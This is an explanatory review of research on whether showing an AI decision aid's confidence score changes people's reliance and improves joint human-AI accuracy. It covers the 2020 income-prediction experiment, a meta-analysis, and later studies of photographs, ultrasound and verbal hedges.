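# Why showing an AI's confidence changes trust but rarely improves joint accuracy

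## What does a confidence score tell a person, and what counts as helping?

A confidence score is a number that an AI decision aid shows beside a prediction to give the probability that the prediction is correct. Decision aids now help people with medical diagnosis, lending, court decisions and forecasting. Usually the aid only advises, and a person makes the final decision. Designers add the score to help that person tell which predictions to follow and which to check. Since about 2020, researchers in human-computer interaction and psychology have run many experiments testing whether this works. People do tend to follow high-scoring predictions more readily, but their final decisions are seldom more accurate than the AI's predictions alone. This is surprising if the score is informative, and researchers are still working out why it happens.

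### A person, a prediction and a number

Suppose an office worker checks emails that her colleagues have reported as suspicious. Each email is either phishing (a fraud meant to steal a password or money) or genuine. She reads one and answers "genuine". After she answers, the screen shows the AI's prediction, "phishing", with "85%" next to it. She then makes the final decision by keeping her answer or adopting the AI's.

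*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) calls this order sequential. In a concurrent design, the prediction appears together with the email, so the experiment can't measure what she would have answered alone. This is one reason the two-step order has become standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found it in 20 of the 22 experiments it reviewed. In a third design, the worker never sees the prediction. She sees at most the score and decides whether to hand the email over to the AI.

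The 85% comes from the same calculation as the prediction. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) computes a probability for every possible answer, and these probabilities sum to 100%. The answer with the largest probability becomes the prediction, and that probability becomes the score. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) uses this definition. If the model gives "phishing" 15%, it must give "genuine" 85%, so the screen shows "genuine, 85%".

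A binary classifier's score runs from 50% to 100%, because it is the larger of two probabilities that sum to 100%. With *k* possible answers the minimum is 1/*k*, so with four it is 25%. Someone used to school marks may read 60% as a modest pass, but on a two-way question it is only a little better than a coin toss.

The score also differs from an overall accuracy figure. "This filter is right 80% of the time" applies equally to every email, whereas a score varies from case to case and is meant to help the worker tell which predictions to trust. The quality of a score depends on two properties, and a score can do well on one and poorly on the other. A score is calibrated if, among predictions shown with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct. Its discrimination is how well it separates the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones; psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity.

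Confidence scores are shown in the hope that people will rely on the AI where its confidence is high and use their own judgement where it is low, as Zhang and colleagues roughly put it. A low score is a reason to doubt the AI's prediction, but it is a reason for a person to prefer their own answer only if they do better than the AI on similar cases. The score can't show whether they do, because it contains no information about the person.

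### Measuring whether people follow the AI

Researchers often describe the effect of a display in terms of trust, by which they might mean either an attitude or a behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) follows the automation researchers Lee and See in calling the attitude trust and the behaviour reliance. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing what people do with the advice.

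For confidence scores, behaviour is a better guide than reported trust, because it determines the final decision and does not always match the trust people report. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person can report high trust in a system mainly because it agrees with her, while another can distrust a system and still have to use it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, noted a discrepancy between self-report and behaviour across several studies, though self-report remained the more common measure. Researchers also tend to write their own questions, so one team's trust ratings are hard to compare with another's. And a questionnaire at the end of a session usually yields one rating for the AI as a whole, whereas confidence scores are meant to get people to treat its predictions differently from case to case.

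Measuring behaviour also requires careful counting. Suppose the worker handles 100 emails. Working alone, she gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. Both are right on 60 emails and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30. Because each email has only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The AI is right on 20 of these emails and the worker on 10.

The switch rate is the share of those 30 disagreements in which she drops her first answer and adopts the AI's. (Where the screen hides the prediction, it is the share of all cases that she delegates.) An override is the opposite choice, a final decision that goes against the AI's prediction. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, write reliance as a conditional probability:

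γ = Pr[ *a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ ]

Here *a* is the final decision, *y*ᴬᴵ is the AI's recommendation and *y*ᴴ is the person's own answer. The condition after the bar restricts the count to cases where the person and the AI disagree. When they agree, reliance is undefined, because the final decision would look the same whether the person followed the AI or ignored it.

The agreement rate drops that condition. It is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's prediction, and it overstates reliance, often badly. If she switches on 9 of the 30 disagreements, her switch rate is 30%. Her agreement rate is 79%, because the 70 emails on which the two agreed from the start count as well. In general, if *m* is the share of cases on which the first answers match and *s* is the switch rate, then

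agreement rate = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

provided she never abandons an answer that the AI shares. A worker who covered the AI's half of the screen with a sticky note would still score 70%.

Easy cases make this worse. Suppose that 50 of the emails have high scores and that her first answer matches the AI's on 45 of them, because most are obvious to anyone. The other 50 are harder and have low scores, and her first answer matches on only 25. If the sticky note covered the scores again, she would still agree with the AI on 90% of the high-score emails and 50% of the low-score ones, so she would seem to be responding sensibly to scores she hadn't seen.

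So the switch rate is the stricter measure, as Zhang and colleagues argue, and later work has mostly taken the same approach. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, counts a person as accepting advice only if they first disagreed with it. Where an experiment recorded no first answers, the paper instead compares the decisions of people who had advice with those of a control group who had none. This comparison gives an estimate for the group but cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

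The display is meant to produce trust calibration rather than a high switch rate. Trust calibration means that a person relies on the AI more where it is more likely to be right. It is a property of the person's behaviour, separate from the calibration of the score. Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from simply enhancing trust. If a new display raises the worker's switch rate from 30% to 50% on every kind of email, it has enhanced her trust without improving its calibration. If her switch rate rises on the high-scoring emails and stays the same or falls on the others, her trust has become better calibrated, whatever happens to the average rate.

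### Better than what?

Unlike these measures, joint accuracy depends on whether decisions are correct. It is the share of final decisions that a person gets right with the AI's help. AI-alone accuracy is the share of the same cases that would be decided correctly if the person always accepted the AI's prediction, which is 80% here.

A switch can raise or lower joint accuracy. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts disagreements into four outcomes. When the AI is right, the person either adopts its answer or sticks with her own wrong one. When the AI is wrong, she either keeps her right answer or gives it up. Suppose that without scores the worker's 9 switches include 6 in which the AI was right and 3 in which she was. Suppose that with scores she makes 15 switches, 11 of them to a right answer and 4 away from one. The numbers are invented, but they add up:

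| How the worker decides | Switch rate | Agreement rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Sees predictions only | 30% | 79% | 73% |
| Sees predictions and scores | 50% | 85% | 77% |
| Always accepts the AI's prediction | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The worker was right 77% of the time with the score and 73% without it, but the company would have made fewer mistakes by letting the filter decide alone. Whether the score helped therefore depends on whether the team is compared with the same worker without the score or with the AI alone. A paper that reports only the first comparison can make a score seem much more helpful than the data justify.

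The first test is easy to pass when the AI is more accurate than the person. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) notes that as people follow the AI more, the accuracy of their decisions converges to the AI's. Anything that gets the worker to switch more often will therefore tend to pull her up from 70% towards 80%, even if she picks the extra switches at random. The AI is right in two of every three disagreements, so six random extra switches would gain her a net two correct decisions on average. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, warn that when the AI is far better than the person, a gain in team accuracy may just mean that the AI's explanation induced blind trust, and the same applies to confidence scores.

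Their paper also describes the opposite mistake. A team may beat both the person and the AI working alone when the display is on, but do just as well when it is off. That team passes the second test even though the display didn't help.

Beating both members of the team has a name, complementarity: joint accuracy higher than the person's alone and higher than the AI's alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, call it complementary performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call it synergy, and keep the word augmentation for a team that merely beats the unaided person. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of losses, that is, measures of error:

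*L*(team) < min{ *L*(person), *L*(AI) }

In the email example, the AI is the better member, so the bar is 80%. The worker could clear it by switching to the AI's answer on 18 of the 20 disagreements where the AI is right and on only 5 of the 10 where she is right. Joint accuracy would then be 83%.

The right comparison depends on whether the AI could be left to do the job alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation, meaning improvement over the unaided person, as a reasonable measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If a person has to sign off on every decision anyway, raising accuracy from 73% to 77% is worthwhile. But where the AI could do the job alone, beating the unaided person shows little, because anyone can do that by copying a more accurate AI. Steyvers and Kumar conclude that it is then unclear why the person is involved at all.

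Complementarity also has limits as a standard. It requires only that the team do better than either the person or the AI alone, so a team that is right 52% of the time achieves it if the person is right 50% of the time and the AI 51%. It doesn't account for the size of the gain or the extra time spent getting it. And as Ferrario and colleagues stress, one can compute it only after the true answers are known, so it can't help a worker judge the email in front of her.

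Many researchers define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this definition leads to contradictions, as it does in the email example. With scores on display, the definition gives 14 cases of over-reliance, where the worker ends up with the AI's wrong answer (the 10 emails that both got wrong, plus 4 where she gave up a right answer), and 9 of under-reliance, where she rejects its right answer. Her main fault would therefore be over-reliance, yet she would have done better by following the AI every time. The definition depends on whether the AI's answer turned out to be right, which she could not have known when she chose. She could in principle calibrate her trust by following the AI more where it is more likely to be right.

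## What did the income-prediction experiment of 2020 find?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a confidence score produces this kind of trust calibration, and whether decisions become more accurate as a result. In their first experiment, people who saw the score did follow the AI more selectively. But the score had no significant effect on joint accuracy, and the final decisions were no better than the AI's own. The puzzle about confidence scores largely began with this experiment.

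### Guessing a stranger's income

Participants read a short profile of a real person and decided whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The profiles came from the Adult dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census that machine-learning researchers often use for practice problems. Participants saw eight of the 14 attributes in each record: age, type of employer, education, marital status, occupation, ethnic background, gender and weekly working hours.

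Papantonis and Belle later adapted the task in *Why not both?* (2023), and the journal version (2025) reproduces one of the profiles. It describes an unmarried white woman of 50 with a high-school education who works 55 hours a week in a managerial job for a private employer. Most people would have some idea of how to answer, but few would be certain.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person completed 20 training profiles and then 40 test profiles. For each test profile, participants gave their own answer, saw whatever their version of the screen showed about the AI, and then made a final decision. They gained 5 cents for every correct final decision and lost 2 cents for every wrong one.

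The screen varied in two ways. Some participants saw the AI's prediction and others did not, and some saw its confidence score and others did not. Combining the two gives four versions:

| | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Score shown | Keeps her answer or adopts the AI's, knowing how confident it is | Keeps her answer or delegates, knowing only how confident the AI is |
| Score hidden | Keeps her answer or adopts the AI's, with no score to go by | Keeps her answer or delegates, knowing nothing about the AI's view of this profile |

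Half the participants in each version worked with a "full" model, which used all eight attributes, and half with a "partial" model, which lacked marital status. This made eight conditions of nine people each.

Every participant also saw the same mix of confident and unconfident predictions. The researchers divided the AI's confidence scores into five equal bands between 50% and 100% and drew eight test profiles from each. A random sample would have contained mostly confident predictions, leaving little data on what people do when the AI is unsure.

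This sampling largely determined the AI's accuracy. The midpoints of the five bands (55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%) average 75%. If the scores are calibrated, the AI should be right on about 75% of a sample with equal numbers of profiles from each band, which matches its actual accuracy.

The screen gave the score as a frequency, "N times out of 10", rather than a percentage. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review of ways to measure and communicate uncertainty, recommends giving ratios a common denominator, preferably a power of ten, because people tend to pay too little attention to denominators. It cites a survey in the United States and Germany in which almost 30% of people could not identify the largest risk among 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1000. The review found no conclusive evidence that frequencies work better than percentages, although people seem to perceive a risk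 as higher when they read it as a frequency. If the same is true of confidence, participants may have read "8 times out of 10" as slightly higher confidence than "80%".

### People switched more when the AI was confident

Participants who saw the score had a higher switch rate than those who did not (*F*(1,64) = 4.64, *p* = .035). The *F* statistic compares the variation between these two groups with the variation within them. The *p*-value is the probability of getting an *F* at least this large if the score made no difference, and here it is just below the customary threshold of .05.

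That result alone shows only that the score increased trust. The evidence for trust calibration is that the effect of showing the score differed across the AI's confidence bands. The evidence for this interaction is much stronger (*F*(4,256) = 15.8, *p* < .001). Among participants who saw the score, the switch rate rose with the AI's confidence above 80%, while among those who did not, it stayed roughly flat across the five bands.

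The flat line is informative because both groups read profiles from the same bands. People without the score could presumably tell that some profiles were harder than others, but they did not rely on the AI more in one band than in another. One possible reason is that a hard profile gives a person grounds to doubt both her own answer and the AI's, so her sense of difficulty alone does little to help her decide whether to switch. The score gave participants information about the AI that they had evidently not been getting from the profiles.

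Participants did not necessarily use the confidence score well. The AI was more accurate than they were in every confidence band, including those below 80% (see the accuracy results below). On yes-or-no questions, the more accurate of the two must also be right more often when they disagree. An average participant who kept her own answer when the AI disagreed with 70% confidence was therefore more likely to be wrong than right, even though 70% may not sound especially reliable.

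Papantonis and Belle argue that the switch rate, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a measure of trust, measures only reliance. Their data in *Why not both?* support this. Participants rated their reliance on the model and their trust in it after each decision. Reliance ratings were about 66% higher when participants switched than when they did not, while trust ratings were only about 8% higher.

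### The decisions did not get measurably better

Participants working alone were right on 65% of the profiles, compared with 75% for the AI. Showing the AI's confidence score had no significant effect on joint accuracy. The human-AI team also did no better than the AI alone on profiles where the AI's confidence was low, where one would most expect a person's judgement to help.

The bonus payments give a rough idea of how accurate the final decisions were. A participant who makes *c* correct decisions out of 40 earns

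5*c* − 2(40 − *c*) = 7*c* − 80 cents.

The average bonus was $1.16, which corresponds to 28 correct decisions, or 70%. By the same formula, people who always kept their own first answers would have earned about $1.02 on average, and people who always accepted the AI's would have earned about $1.30. The actual bonus was halfway between the two, so participants as a whole gained something from the AI but would have gained more by always deferring to it. This average covers all eight conditions, so it can't show how much the confidence score contributed.

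The higher switch rate did not bring a clear gain in accuracy, even though the AI was the better predictor. This is probably partly because the extra switching came at high confidence, where people and the AI would already have agreed on many of the profiles, so showing the score could change fewer decisions. A result that is not significant also doesn't establish that the effect was zero, since an experiment of this size could have missed a modest improvement.

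Later papers sometimes conflate the study's findings on trust and accuracy. Papantonis and Belle, for example, summarise the study as suggesting that confidence information improves trust and joint accuracy more effectively than explanations do. The first experiment supports the claim about trust, but accuracy did not improve significantly. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested explanations of individual predictions, which did not help people distinguish high-confidence predictions from low-confidence ones.

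### Why the authors suspected shared uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues proposed that joint accuracy didn't improve because people and the AI were unsure about the same profiles. On this account, a low score led people to rely on their own judgement, as intended, but on profiles where their judgement was also poor. They described this in terms of error boundaries, which separate the cases a decision-maker gets right from those it gets wrong. If the person's boundary and the AI's are roughly the same, knowing where the AI is likely to fail doesn't help much, because the person is likely to fail there too.

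The data fit this account. People were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, though the gap was smaller at low confidence. A calibrated AI would be right about 55% of the time in the lowest band, so people must have been right less often than that. They averaged 65% across all bands, so they did markedly worse than usual on the profiles where the AI was least accurate.

To see why this matters, suppose that people had instead been right 65% of the time in every band. They would have beaten the AI by ten points in the lowest band and matched it in the next one up. A participant who trusted herself in the lowest band and the AI in the other four would then have been right on

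(65 + 65 + 75 + 85 + 95) / 5 = 77%

of the profiles. That is two points better than the AI alone, with no improvement in her average ability. All that has changed is where her mistakes fall.

But the experiment did not test this explanation. Zhang and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results, and they did not vary how much people and the AI struggled with the same profiles. A simpler explanation is that the participants were not very good at the task. If a person is less accurate than the AI in every band, the score alone gives her no reason to prefer her own answer, whether or not she and the AI find the same profiles hard. A more skilled group might have beaten the AI in the lowest band even if the group's accuracy also fell there. The experiment varied neither the level of people's accuracy nor its pattern across the bands, so the data can't show which was the main obstacle.

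Separating the two would require choosing the people or the profiles deliberately. Papantonis and Belle chose profiles so that the person's confidence and the model's varied independently. *Why not both?* reports that people who saw the score were more accurate than the AI alone. This doesn't prove that shared uncertainty explains the 2020 result, since the two studies differ in other ways, but it does suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which profiles the researchers choose.

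### The model that did not know who was married

The 2020 experiment included one attempt to give people an advantage over the AI. Zhang and colleagues begin their paper with the idea that human experts can contribute domain knowledge that complements the model's. Mechanical Turk workers have no special expertise in census records, so the researchers simulated it by training the partial model without marital status, which participants still saw in every profile. Similarly, a doctor may know something about a patient that is missing from the electronic record.

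If private knowledge of this kind helps people catch the AI's errors, a confidence score should be more useful with the partial model. Some of that model's low scores would occur because it lacked a fact the participant could see, and she could use that fact to decide the case.

Unfortunately, removing marital status only lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 83%, measured before the researchers picked equal numbers of profiles from each band. Presumably the remaining attributes, such as age and working hours, carried much of the same information. So even a participant who used marital status as skilfully as the full model could expect to correct only about one more profile in every hundred, or less than half a profile over a test of 40. The possible gain may have been somewhat greater on the harder profiles, but there is no reason to think it was large.

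This makes the partial model a weak test of whether private knowledge helps. A stronger test would withhold information that the model badly needs and cannot infer from the rest of the profile. The lack of a gain in this experiment is therefore poor evidence about people who know things the model doesn't, such as a doctor who has examined the patient or a loan officer who has spoken to the applicant.

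### Lay participants, small groups and hard cases

The use of lay participants raises a similar doubt. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes a similar income task in which Mechanical Turk workers could consult census statistics and completed 20 practice profiles with feedback. They then classified 65% of a set of difficult profiles correctly, while one author, who knew the data well, got 75% right. The profiles were chosen because the model had low confidence on them during training. This is one person's score, and a model early in training may have low confidence on profiles that a finished model classifies easily. Still, the result hints that an experienced person can do much better than a newcomer on cases where a model has low confidence.

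The age of the data may have made the task harder. Papantonis and Belle point out that US prices had roughly doubled since the 1994 census, and they raised the threshold in their version from $50,000 to $100,000 to compensate. Anyone who judged a 1994 record by present-day wages would greatly overestimate how many people earned more than $50,000. Researchers still use the dataset. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) gave participants the same eight attributes and the original threshold, so doubts about the task also apply to some of the later evidence.

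The groups were also small, with nine people per condition. The main comparison is less fragile because it pools the conditions, comparing 36 people who saw the score with 36 who did not. But only 18 participants saw both a prediction and its score, as they would with a typical decision aid, and only nine of those worked with the full model. Nine people make 360 final decisions in total, so even if they were all equally able, chance alone would typically shift their joint accuracy by two or three percentage points.

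The switch rates for individual bands are based on even less data, because for participants who saw the predictions, only disagreements with the AI count towards the rate. With error rates of 35% for people and 25% for the AI, the two can disagree on at most 60% of profiles, which is fewer than five of the eight in an average band. The interaction is strong enough to hold despite this, but the exact point at which people began to switch more, around 80%, is less certain.

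Unlike the other limitations, the over-sampling of hard cases probably worked in the participants' favour. On ordinary profiles the full model was right 84% of the time. *Who Should I Trust* (2023), another study of income prediction, found in a pilot that unaided people were right on about 70% of randomly picked cases. Comparing figures from two studies is rough, but it suggests that the AI leads unaided people by around 14 points on ordinary profiles, against ten in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Two profiles in five in the experiment had a confidence score below 70%, which gave people more chances to improve on the AI than they would normally have. In everyday use, a model that is right 84% of the time would probably give such low scores much less often, so a person who overrode it only when it was unsure would seldom do so.

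## How often has the result been repeated?

The result of a single experiment with 72 people could easily be wrong, but since 2020 about a hundred experiments have compared a human-AI team with each of its members working alone. On average, the team did worse than the better member alone. Far fewer experiments have tested what a confidence score adds by showing it to some people and hiding it from others. In those, people responded to the score, but it did not consistently improve their decisions.

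### A hundred experiments pooled

Vaccaro and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several displays or measured performance in several ways.

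The experiments scored performance on different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common measure, Hedges' *g*:

*g* ≈ (team's average − baseline's average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much results vary between participants, and the full formula for *g* adds a small correction for sample size. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team's accuracy is about 2.3 points below the baseline.

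On average, the team did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (pooled *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It did much better than the unaided person (*g* = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74), but this figure is probably too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias towards experiments in which the team beat the unaided person. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better member.

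Complementarity, where the team beats both of its members, is clearly more common than this average might suggest. The supplement to the preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) counts 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, and the team beat both members in 140 of them (44%). That count includes differences that could be due to chance, and one experiment can contribute several effect sizes.

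The team did much worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate alone (*g* = −0.54), but usually beat both the person and the AI when the person was more accurate alone (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone got only 55% right and the team 69%, less than the AI. On bird photographs, people alone got 81% right and the team 90%. The negative average therefore comes from experiments in which the AI was more accurate than the person, as it was in the income experiment.

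### Did teams with a score do better?

The supplement also splits the effect sizes by whether participants saw the AI's confidence. These are the pooled values of *g*, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Team compared with | Confidence shown (101 effect sizes) | Confidence not shown (269 effect sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |
| The person alone | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) |
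| The AI alone | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.76) | 0.26 (−0.18 to 0.69) |

Teams that saw the AI's confidence came closer to the performance of their better member, but the difference was not statistically significant. The *p*-values printed with these estimates do not match the intervals, so it is safer to rely on the intervals. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that showing confidence does not affect how well teams do, and they suggest that researchers study it less.

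That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The gap between the two groups in the first row is 0.17. Treating the groups as independent gives an interval around that gap of roughly −0.11 to 0.45. The data are therefore consistent with showing confidence having any effect from slight harm to a fairly large benefit.

Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because nobody decided at random which experiments would show a score. The experiments that did may have used different tasks, different people or a different kind of AI. Relative skill alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose that in a share *q* of the effect sizes the AI was the stronger member. Using the two pooled estimates above, the expected average is

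*q* × (−0.54) + (1 − *q*) × 0.46 = 0.46 − *q*

If *q* were 17 percentage points lower among the experiments that showed confidence, a gap of 0.17 would appear even if the scores had no effect. If *q* were 17 points higher, the true benefit would be twice the observed gap. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by keeping the task and the AI the same and randomly assigning who sees the score.

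Vaccaro and colleagues also did not list confidence among the factors they registered before the analysis. They coded it only as present or absent, so a percentage beside one prediction counts the same as a colour scale covering every possible answer. The null result is a reason to doubt that confidence scores usually bring a large gain, but it is weak evidence about any particular display.

### The missing feedback

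Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn how far to trust a confidence score. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and were never told which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

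Someone who never sees outcomes can't check whether the AI is right 85% of the time when it reports 85% confidence, or whether her own judgment is better than the AI's when its confidence is low. Feedback might therefore make a confidence score more useful. Berger and colleagues found weak evidence that feedback helps human-AI teams in general. Compared with their better member, teams had a *g* of 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −0.01 to 0.69. The Bayes factor was 2.36, so the data fit models with a feedback effect a little over twice as well as models without one.

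The pattern was clearer in experiments where the AI explained its predictions. Teams in those experiments had a *g* of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, although the first figure comes from only 24 effect sizes. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

Berger and colleagues give no separate estimate for experiments that displayed confidence, so their reanalysis can't show whether feedback makes scores useful. It does give less reason to assume that Vaccaro and colleagues' null result holds for scores in general, since most of the underlying experiments gave people no feedback to learn from. The evidence is also correlational, because no experiment in the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways.

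### Switching the score on and off

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers ran a randomised comparison in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023). They asked 135 Mechanical Turk workers to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Each person classified 192 photographs, answering once alone and again after seeing the AI's advice, and then saw the correct answer.

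Half the participants saw the AI's confidence as shades of green across all 16 categories, with darker shades for more likely answers. The other half saw only the AI's first choice, always in the same green. The researchers also assigned each participant to one of three AIs: one much less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. The effect of showing confidence depended on which AI a participant had:

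| AI's accuracy alone | Change in the odds of changing one's first answer | Change in the odds of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Well below people's | +56% | −23% |
| About the same as people's | +41% | No significant change |
| Above people's | −30% | +14% |

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, a 14% rise in the odds of being right means being right about 73% of the time, and a 23% fall means about 64%.

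With the strongest AI, showing its confidence made people change their answers less often, and they were right slightly more often, presumably because they had become choosier about which advice to take. With the weakest AI, they changed their answers more often and did worse. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the weakest AI's confidence misled people because it was badly calibrated, but accuracy and calibration varied together across the three AIs, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

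There are two reasons to treat even the small gain with caution. First, the confidence display also showed the AI's second and third choices, which might have helped a person who could see that the first was wrong. Second, the regression, as described, accounted for the amount of distortion but not for differences between participants. Only 41 people worked with the strongest AI, and 20 of them saw its confidence. If those 20 happened to be better at recognising photographs, their ability could look like an effect of the display.

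The paper also plots each AI's accuracy next to the team's, but it reports no statistical test of whether the team with the confidence score beat the AI. Its positive result is an improvement over people who saw the AI's advice without the score.

### A success that may owe little to the score

Papantonis and Belle used their version of the income task to make the comparison that Tejeda Lemus and colleagues left out. Each of their 112 Mechanical Turk workers saw one of four displays: the model's prediction alone, the prediction with its confidence score, those two plus the model's success rate for each income class, or all three plus explanations. Participants completed 12 practice profiles with feedback and then 16 test profiles without it. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 75%.

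The score did affect how much people relied on the AI. Among participants who saw only the prediction and its score, ratings of reliance were 9.8% higher when the model was confident than when it was not. Ratings hardly varied with the model's confidence in the other three groups, two of which saw a score along with further information. That information may have weakened the score's effect.

After receiving advice, all three groups that saw a confidence score were significantly more accurate than 75%, while the group that saw only predictions was not. This is weaker evidence for confidence scores than it appears, because two of those three groups already averaged above 75% before seeing any advice, and the advice did not significantly improve their answers. Only the group that saw just the prediction and its score both improved significantly on its first answers and beat the AI.

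It isn't clear that the score produced that group's success either. The prediction-only group also improved significantly on its first answers, and the fact that only one group exceeded 75% doesn't establish a difference between them. People in the prediction-only group switched on 50% of disagreements and gained 41 percentage points in accuracy when they switched. People who also saw the score switched on 37% and gained 25 points. Taken at face value, the average gain per disagreement was about 20 points without the score and about 9 with it. Papantonis and Belle warn that there were too few disagreements for a reliable test, but these figures are little evidence that the score helped people better judge when to switch.

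The AI helped most on profiles where the person was unsure and the model was confident. Accuracy on these profiles rose significantly in every group except the one that also saw success rates by class. Even the prediction-only group improved, though its members could not see the model's confidence. People who are unsure may be more willing to take advice, and on these profiles the advice was likely to be good.

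### High and low scores in breast cancer diagnosis

The participants in the studies above were all lay people. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested 28 clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone and then used four versions of an AI aid in turn, with 10 images at each stage. The first version gave only a diagnosis. The second added a probability for each possible diagnosis, and the last two also marked where the suspected tumour was.

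The researchers compared images shown with a diagnosis and a confidence score to images shown with only a diagnosis. They counted scores of at least 90% as high and all others as low. Low scores reduced trust by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and agreement with the AI by 0.19, and clinicians took longer over those images. High scores raised trust and agreement by about 0.1 points each, but neither change was significant. In the abstract, the researchers nevertheless describe the rise in trust as substantial.

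The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret. Clinicians were right about 74% of the time when they saw a diagnosis without a score. The paper reports a fall of 1.5 percentage points with high scores (*p* = .020) and of 8.7 points with low scores (*p* = .675). At least one of these numbers may be a misprint, because it would be odd for the smaller fall to be significant and the much larger one to be so far from it. Rezaeian and colleagues attribute the 1.5-point fall to over-reliance on confident advice, but the evidence for this is weak.

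The design gives further reason for doubt because the confidence scores were not assigned at random. The AI gave low scores to the images it found ambiguous, and clinicians may have distrusted it on those images partly because they could see the ambiguity themselves. All the clinicians completed the stages in the same order, so practice, fatigue and the added tumour markings could have affected the comparison.

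The study also didn't measure how accurate the AI was alone on the images the clinicians saw. The model's reported accuracy of 81% is an overall figure. The clinicians were less accurate than that, but their images might have been harder, so the study can't show whether the AI would have done better alone.

### Uncertainty in words

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested verbal hedges, an alternative to confidence scores for showing that an AI is unsure. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place, then judged whether the AI had picked the right one. When they saw the AI's ordinary message, they accepted 78% of its wrong choices and could not tell right choices from wrong ones.

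The researchers then rewrote the messages to describe the chosen piece precisely, and they added hedges where they knew the AI was wrong. Participants now accepted only 36% of the wrong choices but still accepted 74% of the right ones. In real use, however, no one knows in advance which choices are wrong. The researchers therefore also tested hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance. People deferred to these hedges but did not make better decisions.

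This study used verbal expressions of uncertainty and recorded exchanges, so it did not measure joint accuracy with a numerical score. It does show that people can respond strongly to expressed uncertainty without making better decisions, if the uncertainty does not indicate which of the AI's answers are wrong.

### How the findings compare

The table sets the three experiments that displayed the AI's confidence beside the income experiment of 2020.

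| Experiment | Reliance | Compared with no score | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: income, 72 lay people | Switching rose when the score was above 80% | No significant gain | No better |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues: photographs, 135 lay people | Depended on the AI's accuracy | Worse with the weakest AI, slightly better with the strongest | No test reported |
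| Papantonis and Belle: income, 112 lay people | Rated reliance rose with the score when nothing else was added | No clear evidence of a gain | Better than 75% |
| Rezaeian and colleagues: ultrasound, 28 clinicians | Agreement fell when the score was low | No gain, possibly a small loss | AI not measured on the same images |

The effect on reliance is more general than the effect on accuracy. It appeared in judgments about incomes, photographs and ultrasound images, and among both lay people and clinicians, although its direction and size varied. Any effect researchers found on accuracy was small and could be positive or negative.

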